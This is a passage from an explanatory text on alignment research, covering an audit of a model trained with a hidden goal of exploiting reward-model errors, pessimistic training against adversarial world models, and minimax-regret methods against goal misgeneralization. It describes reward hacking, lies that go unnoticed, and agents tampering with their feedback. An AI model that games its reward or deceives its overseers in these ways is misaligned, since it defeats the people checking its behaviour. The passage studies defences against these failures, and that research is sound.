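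Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how its developers had trained it. After an initial period, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. The three teams that could see a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the errors, and could then read the list or ask the model about it. The quickest team found this data with 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

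That team searched the model's internal features with a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary search for text about unintended AI behaviour later found the same documents just as well. But only the autoencoder could identify features that were active while the model was adding chocolate to a recipe. Some of these concerned errors in reward models, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

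Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that in real cases there may be no small set of documents that explains the problem. Still, the result is discouraging for methods that use only the model's outputs. A reward extracted from these outputs would probably give a high value to chocolate in recipes and to each of the other habits in the sample, but it might not reveal the single goal behind them. An auditor could test this by extracting a reward from behaviour on the 47 errors used in training and checking whether it predicts the five left out.

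The experiment also shows that a model can learn to seek high scores as a general goal, but the developers had to teach it about reward models and train it to exploit them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce this goal.

### Pessimism during training

Developers could instead apply pessimism while the agent is still learning, when its goal is not yet fixed. This requires a set of possible rewards that does not come from the finished policy.

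One proposal uses an adversary that learns a world model, which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Among the models that explain the recorded data almost as well as the best available model, the adversary picks the one that gives the agent the lowest rewards. The agent practises inside this model, then acts in the real world and adds to the data, and the cycle repeats. Letting the adversary choose models that fit the data less well makes the agent more cautious.

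Proponents of pessimism present it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system will avoid a particular harm. Suppose the record includes many lies, each followed by the lowest possible reward. Both "lies lead to punishment" and "lies that people notice lead to punishment" explain the record. The adversary can choose the first, under which a clever lie is punished as much as a clumsy one, so the agent learns to avoid both, even if the second explanation is more likely. The same argument applies to an agent that might tamper with its own feedback. Proponents add that pessimism also helps against goal misgeneralization, because the agent can try novel actions inside the model and learn there that they end badly.

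The idea also works for questions of fact. Suppose a camera films a diamond, and developers train a network to report whether the diamond is still there, using labels from people who watched the video. The network could learn to report the truth, or it could learn to report what a viewer would believe, which is wrong when a thief fools the camera. Developers could train several networks and raise an alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is missing. This works if at least one network has learned to report the truth, even if the developers don't know which one.

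In CoinRun, every recorded reward came from a coin at the end of a level. If the adversary can choose only between rewards for the coin and rewards for the end, the agent learns to get the coin and reach the end. But "a reward for a coin that is at the end" fits the record equally well. Under that reward, no action is worth anything in a level where the coin has been moved, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. A penalty on complicated explanations might exclude this reward, but the developers would have to set the penalty so that it does not also exclude the intended reward.

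Proponents accept that an agent cannot act if the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action. They suggest adding records of safe actions, or being pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. There is also a proof that an idealised pessimistic agent with a mentor will do at least as well as the mentor. This eases the worry that caution makes agents perform worse, but real agents are neural networks that only approximate the idealised one.

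Also, practice helps only if the adversary's world contains the right situations. If its model generates levels like those in the record, the coin is always at the end, and the agent's network may learn to run right as before.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using an adversary that chooses levels instead of rewards. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner scores 0.99 on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it can stop with this one. An adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret would choose only those with the cheese elsewhere, where this mouse scores 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case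 regret is within some margin of the minimum also comes within that margin of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

The measure has to be regret rather than the lowest score. If walls completely cut off the cheese in one maze, every policy scores zero there, so all policies have the same lowest score and the mouse has no reason to look for the cheese elsewhere. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to pick it.

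In the experiments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until enough of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one, about 10% in two of the three games and about 1% in the third. Methods that favoured levels with high regret were mostly more robust, and in the cheese-in-the-corner game they all learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished the two. In the hardest game, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score poorly. When no training level distinguished the goals, the most flexible method could still succeed, but only if its random edits to levels could create one that did.

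This approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may have specified it badly there, and suggest that future work treat the goal as uncertain in such cases. The safety case for honesty has a similar weakness, because it relies on a record in which every lie led to punishment. If people failed to notice 20 lies in 1,000 and rewarded them, "lies that people notice lead to punishment" would fit the record exactly, but "lies lead to punishment" would not. The adversary can keep the second explanation only if its limit allows for that many errors, and a limit that loose also allows many other explanations that would stop the agent from doing useful things. As with an ensemble trained on shared labels, a mistake that runs through the whole record is hard to guard against by planning for the worst case.
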